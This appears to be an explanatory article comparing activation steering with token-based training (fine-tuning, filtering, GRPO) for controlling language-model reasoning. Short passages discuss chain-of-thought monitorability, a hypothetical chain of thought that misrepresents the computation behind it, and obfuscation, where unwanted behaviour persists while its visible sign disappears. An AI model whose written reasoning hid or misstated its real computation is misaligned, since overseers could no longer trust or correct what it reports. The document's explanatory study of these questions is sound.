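# Controlling language model reasoning: changing hidden activations compared with supervising output tokens

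## What does it mean to control reasoning through activations or through tokens?

Controlling a language model's reasoning means changing how the model works through a problem before it answers. A language model is a program that generates text one piece at a time, and many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Developers may want that reasoning to be shorter, more careful, less swayed by a user's mistaken opinion, or more likely to lead to the right answer.

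Developers can control a model's reasoning through its text or through its hidden activations, the lists of numbers it computes while producing each piece of text. With text, they can train the model on reasoning they have chosen, reward it for good answers, discard bad samples, or edit the reasoning as it appears. With activations, they can add to the numbers directly or train the model until the numbers come close to a target. Training on text is more established. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues recount in *From Weights to Activations* (2026) that adding to activations grew out of interpretability research, with researchers first altering activations to find out what parts of a network did, and only later to control behaviour.

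### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. These neural networks read and write tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token in a prompt, the model first looks up the token's embedding, a row of numbers in a table that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The embedding becomes the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector to which each layer adds its result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another.

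Each layer has two parts. The attention part gathers information from the residual streams of the current token and earlier ones. The feed-forward part then processes the current token's vector alone. In a simplified version of the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues use in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the vector x after layer l is

x(l) = x(l−1) + attention(l) + feedforward(l)

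These vectors are long. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers.

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the last position with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and sum the products. This gives each token a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

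P(token i) = exp(score i) / sum of exp(score j) over all tokens j

The sampling program draws the next token according to these probabilities, or just takes the likeliest one.

Each layer adds a vector to the residual stream, so a researcher can add one more. Elhage and colleagues note that whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A steering vector is a fixed direction that a researcher adds to the stream to make a behaviour more or less likely. Before adding it, the researcher multiplies it by a number called the steering strength.

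### Why the chain of thought is both output and input

The new token joins the end of the text, and the longer text becomes the input for the next step. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write this as

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k))

where S(k) is the text after k steps, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". They compare the process to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory resets every ten seconds and you may add one word each time. Anything you need later must be on the board, or you have to work it out again. Real models do keep a cache of earlier activations to save time, but it normally holds nothing that the model could not recompute from the tokens.

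Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through the chain of thought. Inside the network, information moves from earlier layers to later ones, and attention carries it forward to later tokens. It can return to an earlier layer only through a written token, which enters the first layer as input.

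Steering a model's activations may change the tokens it writes, and those tokens affect every later step, even after the steering stops. Editing a sentence in the chain of thought likewise changes the activations from that point on. The timing of an edit also matters; in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), inserted sentences worked better at the start of the reasoning than in the middle or near the end.

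The chain of thought is not necessarily a full account of the computation. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 but writes them as 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, adding ten to each and subtracting it again when it reads them back. The program works, but anyone who takes the written numbers at face value will be wrong about what it is computing. Korbak and colleagues are more optimistic. They think current models mostly use words in the ordinary way because they learned from human text, though they also regard the chain of thought as incomplete.

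### Training and probing

A model's weights are numbers that are set in training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Supervised fine-tuning changes them to make the model more likely to produce chosen example text. Error is usually measured by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, to reason at length, using 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model.

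Reinforcement learning needs no example text. The model writes its own complete responses (rollouts), a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final output, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Process supervision also scores or labels the intermediate steps. Korbak and colleagues observe that, under a pure outcome reward, the chain of thought is trained much like activations are. The grader doesn't score it, and it changes only through its contribution to the answer.

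A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek-R1 is a well-known example. Its developers trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, then distilled its reasoning into smaller models, which many experiments use. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared five of these smaller models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The reasoning models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and a larger share of those sentences expressed uncertainty or switched to a different approach.

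A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the model's state from its activations without changing them. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which simple probes predicted with high accuracy whether an intermediate solution was correct.

### The signal and the place of change

Activations and tokens can play two different roles in these methods. Every method needs a signal that indicates how the reasoning should change, and it has to make a change somewhere, whether in the text, the activations or the weights. Choosing the signal does not determine where to make the change, or vice versa.

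Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to ignore irrelevant cues, such as a user's remark that they like a wrong answer. One version of the training used the text the model wrote without the cue as its target, and another used the model's activations without the cue. Both versions changed the weights. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, used a reward based on the written answer to learn a change to the activations. They froze all the original weights and trained only one vector per layer, which the model adds to its residual stream.

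| Method | Signal | Place of change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors computed from activations | Activations | Activations | Venhoff and colleagues compared average activations and added or subtracted the resulting vector during generation |
| Vectors trained on a token-based reward | Tokens | Activations | Sinii and colleagues trained one vector per layer on whether the final answer was correct |
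| Weights trained to match activations | Activations | Weights | Irpan and colleagues trained models towards the activations they had without the cue |
| Weights trained on text | Tokens | Weights | Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 reasoning traces |
| Text edited during generation | Tokens | Text | Muennighoff and colleagues appended "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning |

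"Activations versus tokens" refers to the two ends of this range, where the signal and the change are either both in the activations or both in the text.

This distinction affects how to interpret experiments. Irpan and colleagues compare two versions of their method that both change the weights, so a difference in results probably comes mainly from the signal. Sinii and colleagues keep the signal fixed and vary the place of change by comparing their vectors with full fine-tuning on the same reward. Comparing computed steering vectors with supervised fine-tuning varies both the signal and the place of change, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

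The table's rows overlap. Venhoff and colleagues chose which activations to average by having GPT-4o label sentences in the written reasoning, so even their signal starts from text. The table also leaves out some places to intervene. The method in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) blocks words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" during sampling, after the model has computed its activations but before it outputs a token.

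### A toy example

Suppose a model has only two tokens, "Wait" and "So", and a residual stream of two numbers. At some point in its reasoning the final hidden state is (1, 2). The output vector for "Wait" is (1, 0) and the one for "So" is (0, 1). The dot products give "Wait" a score of 1 and "So" a score of 2, so

P(Wait) = e¹ / (e¹ + e²) ≈ 0.27

Adding the steering vector (1, 0) with a strength of 2 changes the state to (1, 2) + 2 × (1, 0) = (3, 2). The scores become 3 and 2, and P(Wait) rises to 0.73. The weights haven't changed, so without the vector the state is (1, 2) and P(Wait) is 0.27 again.

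Training can also make "Wait" more likely. With "Wait" as the target, we take one gradient step of size 0.2 on the cross-entropy, changing only the two output vectors. The gradient for each output vector is the hidden state times the error in that token's probability. The error is 0.27 − 1 = −0.73 for "Wait" and 0.73 − 0 = 0.73 for "So". The step adds 0.2 × 0.73 × (1, 2), or about (0.15, 0.29), to the vector for "Wait" and subtracts the same amount from the vector for "So". The new vectors are roughly (1.15, 0.29) and (−0.15, 0.71). For the state (1, 2), the scores are now 1.73 and 1.27, which raises P(Wait) from 0.27 to about 0.61.

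That rise is smaller than the one steering produced, but the training step changes the weights for every later use. Suppose the model reaches the state (2, 1) in an unrelated problem. The training step raises P(Wait) there from 0.73 to about 0.90, although nobody trained on that state. For a state at right angles to the training state, such as (2, −1), P(Wait) does not change. By contrast, the steering vector adds 2 to the score of "Wait" in every state while it is on.

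Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put this contrast in general form. Many operations inside a transformer turn a vector h into Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a constant vector. With a strength of m, the changed operation is

(W + mΔW)h + (b + mΔb)

Steering changes only b, so it contributes the same mΔb whatever h is. Fine-tuning can also change W, which contributes mΔWh, a term that depends on h. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer numbers, leaves W frozen and trains an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. For an operation with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a steering vector has 4,096 adjustable numbers, LoRA at rank 4 has 32,768, and the full matrix has nearly 17 million.

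Real models are more complicated than the toy model. Troitskii and colleagues looked for counterparts of the direction (1, 0) in an 8-billion-parameter model related to DeepSeek-R1. They split its activations into 32,768 features and selected the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. Adding some of the features that raised it quickly made the model write "wait" over and over, and subtracting them made the word disappear.

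Making "Wait" more likely does not necessarily produce more rethinking. *Oops, Wait* (2026) examines where the word appears relative to a jump in the probability of the answer. A "Wait" before the jump tends to introduce further reasoning or reconsideration, while one after it tends to introduce a check or a restatement.

A third way to get "Wait" into the reasoning is to add it to the text. The model's next step then starts from a text that ends in "Wait", with no edit to the hidden state or the output vectors. Muennighoff and colleagues used this method to raise their model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%, a difference of two problems out of 30. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, tried it on Qwen3.5-4B after reinforcement learning that had cut off every rollout at about 4,000 tokens. They removed the model's answer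 and appended "Wait" up to four times. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, AIME accuracy did not change, and scores on science and coding tests rose by five points at most. The effect of editing the text depends on how training has already changed the weights.

### Criteria for comparing methods

Ostermann and colleagues propose eight criteria for judging ways of adapting a model, including specificity, data efficiency and reversibility. Most of the argument about controlling reasoning concerns four broader criteria.

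Reliability is whether a method consistently produces the intended change across prompts and tasks without damaging other abilities. Interpretability is whether the method helps people understand why the model reasons as it does. Cost covers the data and computing power for training, any extra work for each response, and access to the model. Adding a vector requires control over the model's internals, which most customers of a commercial model do not have. Robustness is whether the control holds when something works against it, such as a user who words a prompt to get around it, or further training that rewards the unwanted behaviour. A particular worry is obfuscation, where the behaviour remains but its visible sign disappears.

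## How does changing hidden activations change the reasoning?

To steer a model towards a behaviour such as backtracking, researchers first need a direction in the residual stream associated with that behaviour. They usually find it with the difference-of-means method, which averages the model's activations while it backtracks and subtracts its average activations overall. Adding the resulting vector to the activations makes the model backtrack more, and subtracting it makes the model backtrack less. It is much less clear whether this steering improves the model's answers.

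### The difference-of-means method

Venhoff and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models in 2025. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, including mathematical logic, spatial reasoning, lateral thinking and causal reasoning. They collected responses of up to 1,000 tokens from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and ran steering experiments on three of these models: Qwen with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, and Llama with 8 billion.

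GPT-4o split each response into passages and gave each passage one of six labels: restating the task, deduction, adding knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty, or backtracking (dropping the current approach for another). The researchers made vectors for the last four. They left out restating the task because it happens once, at the start, and deduction because every language model does it.

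For one behaviour and one layer, the method goes as follows.

1. Take the activations for each passage with the right label, using up to ten tokens and including the token just before the passage. At that earlier token the model is about to switch into the behaviour.
2. Average these activations within each response, and then across all responses that contain the behaviour. Call the result m(behaviour).
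3. Subtract the average over the full dataset, m(all):

u = m(behaviour) − m(all)

4. Rescale u to the length of the average activation, so that vectors for different behaviours have comparable effects. With ‖ ‖ for the length of a vector:

v = u × ‖m(all)‖ / ‖u‖

5. Choose the layer where the vector matters most.
6. While the model generates new text, replace the activation x at that layer with x + v to encourage the behaviour, or x − v to discourage it.

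Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Activations average (3, 1) in backtracking passages and (1, 1) overall, so the difference is (2, 0). This difference has a length of 2, and the overall average has a length of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. Rescaling the difference to match the overall average's length gives (2, 0) × 1.41 / 2 = (1.41, 0).

The subtraction removes only what backtracking passages share with everything else. If a model usually expresses doubt just before it backtracks, the backtracking vector also contains some of the activation for doubt. Venhoff and colleagues found a moderate similarity between their vectors for uncertainty and backtracking, although most pairs of vectors pointed in quite different directions.

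### Choosing a layer

These steps give a candidate vector for every layer. One way to compare them is activation patching, which means changing an activation, running the rest of the model again and measuring how much the output changes. This takes a new run for every layer and every passage. Attribution patching is a cheaper estimate:

change in L ≈ v · (gradient of L with respect to x)

Here L is a number calculated from the model's next-token predictions. The gradient lists how quickly L changes as each number in the activation changes. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all layers. If the gradient in the example above is (0.3, −0.1), adding (1.41, 0) should change L by about 1.41 × 0.3 = 0.42. This estimate assumes that L changes at a constant rate as the vector is added, which is a strong assumption when the added vector is as long as a typical activation.

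Venhoff and colleagues averaged the size of this estimate over all the labelled passages, and the average peaked in the middle layers. It was also high in the Llama model's first few layers, but the vectors there closely resembled the embeddings of particular tokens, so the researchers did not use those layers. They chose layer 12 for all four behaviours in the Llama model, layers 15 to 18 in the small Qwen model and layers 24 to 29 in the large one.

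They then steered the models on 50 new tasks. Adding the vector for backtracking, uncertainty or example testing increased the share of the reasoning that showed that behaviour, and subtracting it reduced the share. This is good evidence that the vectors affect what the models write. But GPT-4o labelled both the passages used to build the vectors and the steered responses, so a consistent labelling error could have gone unnoticed. The researchers acknowledge that it produced both false positives and false negatives. They also measured only behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that backtracks more gets more answers right.

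### Separating the strategies

Later methods try to make the vector more specific. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, argue that averages mix several strategies together, because it is hard to find passages that differ in one strategy and nothing else. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few items in a large stock of directions, called features:

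x ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …

Each f is a feature, each z is how active that feature is, and b is a constant vector. The autoencoders had 65,536 features, but only 50 could be active at a time. Because so few are active, each feature tends to stand for one recognisable thing.

The right feature is hard to find among 65,536. Fang and colleagues searched in two stages. They first multiplied every feature by the model's output vectors, which shows how much the feature raises each token's score. They kept a feature if at least two of the ten tokens it raised most were keywords for a reasoning strategy and it raised each of them enough. This left 143 features for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 357 for Qwen3-8B. In the second stage, they steered with each remaining feature on a small set of old AIME problems. GPT-4o judged whether the next 512 tokens showed the strategy more clearly than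 an unsteered continuation did, and they used the feature with the best record as the steering vector.

The final test used AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Three language models judged the results by vote. On AIME, the steered text showed the intended strategy more clearly in 76% of cases, compared with 62% for vectors made in the style of Venhoff and colleagues. On GPQA, the figures were 87% and 72%. The advantage varied a lot by strategy. For the Llama model on AIME, the figures were 69% and 67% for backtracking, but 76% and 48% for checking a result by a different method.

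Simply raising the keywords' scores did much worse, at 41% on AIME. In one example, it made the model write "another", but the model kept testing values of the same variable. With the feature, the model looked for a different approach.

In their main experiments, Fang and colleagues steered at the last layer. No attention comes after that layer, so the feature vector they added cannot directly affect the activations of later tokens. It can only shift the scores for the next token, and the reasoning changes because the model continues from different words. The vector shifts the scores of the whole vocabulary, which evidently makes it more useful than a short list of keywords. In Qwen3-8B, features from all tested layers beyond about the twentieth worked similarly well.

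Fang and colleagues also report a 7-point improvement in accuracy, measured only on problems the model had first got wrong. They appended "wait" to the model's reasoning and steered what followed towards a strategy chosen by a small trained selector. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, the Llama model corrected 33% of its errors this way, compared with 21% with "wait" alone and 22% with a difference-of-means vector. On AIME 2025, the rates were 6%, 1% and 2%.

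The share of wrong answers corrected was 7 percentage points higher than with "wait" alone, averaged over two models and three tests. For a model that gets 80 of 100 problems right, that would fix one or two more of its 20 errors. In practice nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, so the treatment would also be applied to correct ones, and the experiment did not measure how many of those it would make wrong.

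### Steering according to the current state

None of the vectors described so far change as the model works through a problem. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026) choose each vector based on the current state of the reasoning. They also have a different aim, which is to make repeated attempts at a problem differ while still making progress. Reasoning models often produce near-identical solutions when sampled several times, which wastes the extra attempts.

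They first ran each model on 200 maths problems and split the reasoning into steps at blank lines. At the start of each step they measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

H = −(sum over all tokens of P × log P)

Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely. At the fifth of points with the highest entropy, the researchers sampled 32 possible next steps, removed near-duplicates, and had GPT-5.6 judge which ones made real progress. Two doctoral students reviewed 200 of these judgements, and both accepted 86.5% of them. For each point, the researchers then averaged the activations of the steps that made no progress and subtracted this average from the activation of each step that did.

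This is still a difference of means, but both sides share the same preceding text, so the topic and the stage of the solution largely cancel out. The researchers then grouped the points into eight to ten regions with similar activations and stored four to eight directions for each.

When the model reaches an uncertain point in a new problem, the method finds the closest region and picks one of its directions at random. It adds that direction until the step ends, more strongly when the uncertainty is greater. The random choice keeps the attempts varied.

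On Qwen3-8B, average accuracy over six maths tests rose from 67.6% to 71.0%, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts rose from 75.2% to 81.9%. The best competing method, which samples using predictions from the model's intermediate layers, reached 69.7% and 79.0%. The gain with four attempts is larger, but it is useful only if there is a way to pick out the correct answer. Some of the most striking gains also come from very small tests. With four attempts, Qwen3-4B went from 70.0% to 83.3% on AIME 2025, which is four more problems out of 30. On MATH-500, where there was little room to improve, its four-attempt score went from 97.2% to 98.4%.

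The researchers removed each part of the method in turn. Performance fell most when the method ignored the current state in choosing a direction, which lowered the four-attempt score by up to 5% of its value. This supports the idea that no single direction represents "progress" throughout a solution.

### Steering by editing an explanation

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) uses words to specify a steering vector. It relies on a natural language autoencoder, which is a pair of trained models. One writes an English explanation of an activation, and the other reconstructs an approximation of the activation from that explanation. Editing the explanation before the second model reads it gives a different activation, and the difference between the two activations is the steering vector.

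Vitenko took one correct solution by Qwen3-1.7B to an AIME problem and found 35 places where the next paragraph began with a word such as "Wait" or "But". The last paragraph of each explanation predicted what the model would write next. Vitenko replaced it with a prediction that the model would carry on with the derivation. If e is the original explanation, e′ the edited one and R the model that rebuilds activations, the difference at each place is

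d = R(e′) − R(e)

Rescaling each difference to length 1, averaging them and rescaling again gives a single direction, N. During generation, the method adds N at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens of the response:

x′ = x + s‖x‖N

With a strength s of 1, the added vector is as long as the activation itself. Zhang and colleagues' formula adds a far shorter vector, with a length of at most 1, while Vitenko measured an average activation length of about 900 at roughly the same layer of the same model. Either the formula leaves out a scaling factor or a tiny change had a surprisingly large effect.

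Single edits did roughly what their wording suggested. At ordinary paragraph breaks, an edit predicting doubt raised the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%. Just before a "Wait", an edit predicting continuation lowered the rate at which the model went on to express doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it only to 94.1%.

With the averaged direction, Qwen3-1.7B used 45.8% fewer tokens on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and its accuracy fell by 0.8 points. On MATH-500 it used 31.3% fewer tokens and lost 3.1 points. With a difference-of-means vector built from 297 solutions, it used 20.1% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and lost 1.5 points. On a set of competition problems, the averaged direction lowered accuracy by 7.0 points. Vitenko also used a linear mapping to transfer the direction N to larger Qwen3 models, which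 then used 30% to 35% fewer tokens on a set of MATH problems but still lost 3.2 to 5.6 points on competition problems.

It is unclear how much the explanations contribute. The autoencoder reconstructed activations from reasoning much less accurately than activations from web text and chat, and in one example its explanation quoted a sentence that was not in the solution. Vitenko did not test whether two handwritten sentences, one about checking and one about continuing, would have produced nearly the same vector.

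### Does more checking mean better reasoning?

Reasoning models backtrack and express doubt more than ordinary models, and they also solve more problems. It is tempting to conclude that steering a model towards these behaviours will make it reason better. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested whether the behaviours that reasoning models show more often are the ones that go with correct answers. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 language and vision-language models on six tests, and GPT-4o marked which of nine behaviours each response contained. For each behaviour they calculated what they call lift:

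lift = P(correct, if the behaviour is present) − P(correct, if it is absent)

Reasoning models corrected themselves, tested hypotheses and expressed uncertainty far more often than comparable ordinary models, but none of these behaviors had a high lift. Matching confidence to the strength of the argument was among the best predictors, and it was about equally common in both kinds of model.

Hard questions could explain part of this, since they produce both more doubt and more errors. So the researchers also sampled eight responses to each of 250 MATH-500 problems and compared responses to the same problem. The table gives the results for text models, in percentage points.

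| Behaviour | Lift, all questions | Same question, reasoning model | Same question, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-matched confidence | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Self-correction | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Expressed uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |

For the reasoning model, the link between doubt and wrong answers disappears when responses to the same question are compared, so question difficulty probably explains most of it. Self-correction looks better in this comparison than in the overall figures. Among responses where GPT-4o had found an error, it was also strongly linked to success, with a difference of 39 points. This makes sense because a model can only benefit from correcting itself if it has made a mistake.

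The confidence figures need more caution because GPT-4o could see the correct answer while labelling, and may have been quicker to call the model overconfident when the model's answer was wrong. Responses labelled as having well-matched confidence were correct 99.6% of the time, so the label may mostly reflect whether the answer was correct. However, GPT-4o gave this label to only 3.4% of the text responses that it considered lucky guesses, so it was not just marking correct answers.

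Unlike the figures above, Vitenko's experiments show the effect of adding a behaviour, in this case doubt. Subtracting N at a quarter of full strength, instead of adding it, raised the number of paragraphs expressing doubt from 28.7 to 53.2 per response. Accuracy changed by −0.6 points (95% confidence interval −3.5 to +2.3), so there was no sign of a benefit. At full strength, more than half the responses reached the length limit and accuracy fell by 5 points.

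Removing doubt did not improve accuracy either, and the loss grew with difficulty. On MATH-500, Vitenko found no loss on the easiest of five levels and a loss of 8.2 points on the hardest. The most likely explanation is that a few episodes of doubt matter a great deal, and a vector that adds or removes doubt everywhere affects them in the same way as the rest. In 1,000 unsteered responses, only 1.8% of the episodes turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41% left an already correct answer unchanged.

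Vitenko tried two ways to keep the steering from suppressing useful checks, and neither helped much. The first used a probe trained to predict at each paragraph break whether a useful check was about to begin. The probe did fairly well, scoring 0.84 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but switching off the steering when it predicted a useful check preserved no more accuracy than switching it off at random, and saved fewer tokens. The second built the steering vector only from unnecessary checks, which made almost no difference because that vector was nearly identical to one built from useful checks.

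### Can correctness itself be steered?

If backtracking and doubt are poor targets, a researcher might try steering directly towards correctness. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, using a setting small enough to search thoroughly. They trained a model with 3 million parameters on ChainSearch, a number puzzle in which the model combines six given numbers to reach a target and writes BACK when it abandons an attempt. The model solved about 71% of the puzzles.

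In an arithmetic puzzle with the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the model can multiply 10 by 50 to get 500, then subtract 75. In many puzzles, a wrong move uses up numbers that are still needed, so the model has to go back to an earlier step. A program can check after every step whether the target is still within reach, but researchers rarely have such an exact label for ordinary reasoning.

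Probes on the model's activations predicted whether the final answer would be right. They did better than chance early in the solution, and their score rose to about 0.94 by the end, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.

Nwadike and colleagues then made steering vectors from the probes' weights, from the difference between average activations in correct and incorrect cases, and by training vectors directly to make a correct final answer more likely. They tried the vectors at different strengths, in different layers and parts of the network, and at different points in the solution.

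None of the vectors consistently helped. Some tests steered attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer. In the best of these results on 256 puzzles, a trained vector corrected five answers and spoiled three, and a difference of means corrected five and spoiled four. Steering with the probes on all 22 available heads corrected three answers and spoiled seven. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse. Each test used 256 or 512 puzzles, so it could easily miss a real improvement of one or two points, but it would have shown a large one.

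A probe can succeed where steering fails because the two tasks need different information. A probe may be able to predict success just by detecting that the numbers are getting close to the target, but steering has to get the model to choose the right operation. That operation depends on the puzzle, while a fixed vector makes the same change to the activations whether the right move is 10 × 50 or 8 × 25.

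The trained vectors were also at a disadvantage because Nwadike and colleagues trained them to improve the final answer after reasoning that the model had already written, but in the test the model wrote new reasoning with the vectors in place. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because it trains the vectors on rollouts that the model produces while they are in place.

Zhang and colleagues' gains do not necessarily contradict this result. Their models were at least several hundred times larger, and they chose a direction based on the state of the reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues made separate vectors for different kinds of position, such as the first number in an operation or the word BACK, but they did not change the vector depending on which numbers were still available.

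## How does supervising tokens change the reasoning?

Text can be more specific to a problem than a fixed steering vector. A written solution to an arithmetic puzzle contains the right move for that puzzle, and a grader can check the answer to each puzzle. Training on text puts this information into the weights.

The methods differ in how much of the text the developer fixes in advance, but one formula from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) covers most of them. Leaving aside a division by the length of the response, training moves the weights in the direction

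sum over t of c(t) × ∇ log P(o(t) | q, o(1), …, o(t−1))

Here q is the question and o(t) is the t-th token of the response. The gradient ∇ log P is the change in the weights that raises that token's log-probability fastest. The coefficient c(t) sets how strongly training raises the token's probability or, if c(t) is negative, lowers it.

| Method | Who writes the text | Coefficient of a token |
|---|---|---|
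| Supervised fine-tuning | A person or another model | 1 |
| Filtering | Usually the model itself | 1 if the response passes a test, otherwise 0 |
| Outcome reward | The model, during training | One positive or negative number for the whole response |
| Process supervision | The model, during training | A number that can differ from step to step |

### Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces

For a trace of T tokens, the loss is

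L = −(1/T) × sum over t of log P(o(t) | q, o(1), …, o(t−1))

This loss is the cross-entropy from the toy example, averaged over the trace. At every position, the model receives the question and the trace so far, and is trained to predict the next token of the trace. A trace of 5,000 tokens supplies 5,000 targets, which helps explain how Muennighoff and colleagues got such good results with 1,000 questions.

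Every token in the trace is a training target. Suppose the model gives three of them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the gradients with respect to their logits are −0.1, −0.5 and −0.9, so the least probable token tends to change the weights most. The loss is the same whether that token is the step that solves the problem or a turn of phrase the writer likes.

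Training also differs from use, because during training the model always continues the trace's earlier tokens, but afterwards it has to continue its own, including mistakes that no trace contained. The vectors that Nwadike and colleagues trained on finished reasoning had the same problem.

Training a model to copy good traces still works very well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) fine-tuned smaller open models on 800,000 samples made with the full R1 model, without using reinforcement learning on them. For comparison, it also trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no R1 traces. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 and 55.0% on GPQA, while the fine-tuned model of the same size scored 72.6% and 62.1%.

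The fine-tuned model copied reasoning that reinforcement learning had produced in a far larger model, so the comparison was not between two independent ways of learning to reason. The result supports only the narrower claim that, once good reasoning exists, a small model gains more from copying it than from trying to rediscover it. The text version of Irpan and colleagues' consistency training also works by copying.

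### Filtering

In filtering, also called rejection sampling, the model writes the traces. The developer samples several responses to each question and fine-tunes the model on those that pass a test, usually whether the final answer is correct. The loss stays the same, except that failed responses contribute nothing to it.

The developer controls which responses are used for training, but not their content. Once a response is selected, the model is trained to produce every token in it, including any mistake that a later mistake happened to cancel.

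The test also shifts the training data toward problems that the model already solves often. If the model solves one problem 75% of the time and another 12.5% of the time, then out of 16 samples of each, an average of 12 pass for the first and 2 for the second. Six in every seven training traces therefore come from the easier problem. A developer can cap the number of traces per problem, but a problem that the model never solves still contributes none.

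*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model for agents in the physical world, trained with two rounds of reinforcement learning. After the first round, its developers sampled long reasoning from the model and filtered it, keeping about a million examples. They then trained a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these examples and started the second round from that copy. They said they did this because reinforcement learning improves reasoning but is an inefficient way to produce a lot of it.

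One of the three filters favours questions for which the retained samples give the same answer. This guards against lucky guesses, but not against errors the model makes consistently.

### Outcome rewards

Filtering throws failed responses away. Reinforcement learning uses them, by making their tokens less likely. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The model writes a group of G rollouts for one question, and each rollout i gets a reward r(i). In its simplest form, the advantage of a rollout is its reward minus the group's average:

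A(i) = r(i) − mean(r)

The policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, is then

(1/G) × sum over i of [A(i) × sum over t of ∇ log P(o(i,t) | q, o(i,1), …, o(i,t−1))]

Training makes rollouts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. If all of them earn the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can go and penalises drift from an earlier version of the model.

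DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, sampling 16 responses per question, without first doing supervised fine-tuning. The model was rewarded for giving a correct answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward did not depend on length or reflection, but the responses grew much longer, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became more common.

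Those two changes may mean less than they appear to. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that the base model wrote "wait" and "aha" before any reinforcement learning, and that R1-Zero's more reflective responses were not necessarily more accurate. It also attributes part of the growth in length to GRPO, which divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. This penalizes wrong responses less per token when they are longer. With an advantage of −0.5, each token of a wrong 500-token response gets −0.001, but each token of a wrong 5,000-token response gets only −0.0001. Removing this division when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model made its wrong responses substantially shorter without hurting its reasoning performance.

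They also removed a second division. Standard GRPO divides every advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, illustrates the problem with a group of eight rollouts that splits seven to one. The effect is moderate. Without the division, the absolute values of the advantages in a seven-to-one group add up to 44% of the total for an evenly split group. With the division, they add up to 66%.

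Every token in a rollout gets the same credit, whichever version the developer uses. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that an outcome reward can therefore reinforce a faulty step that happens to lead to the right answer.

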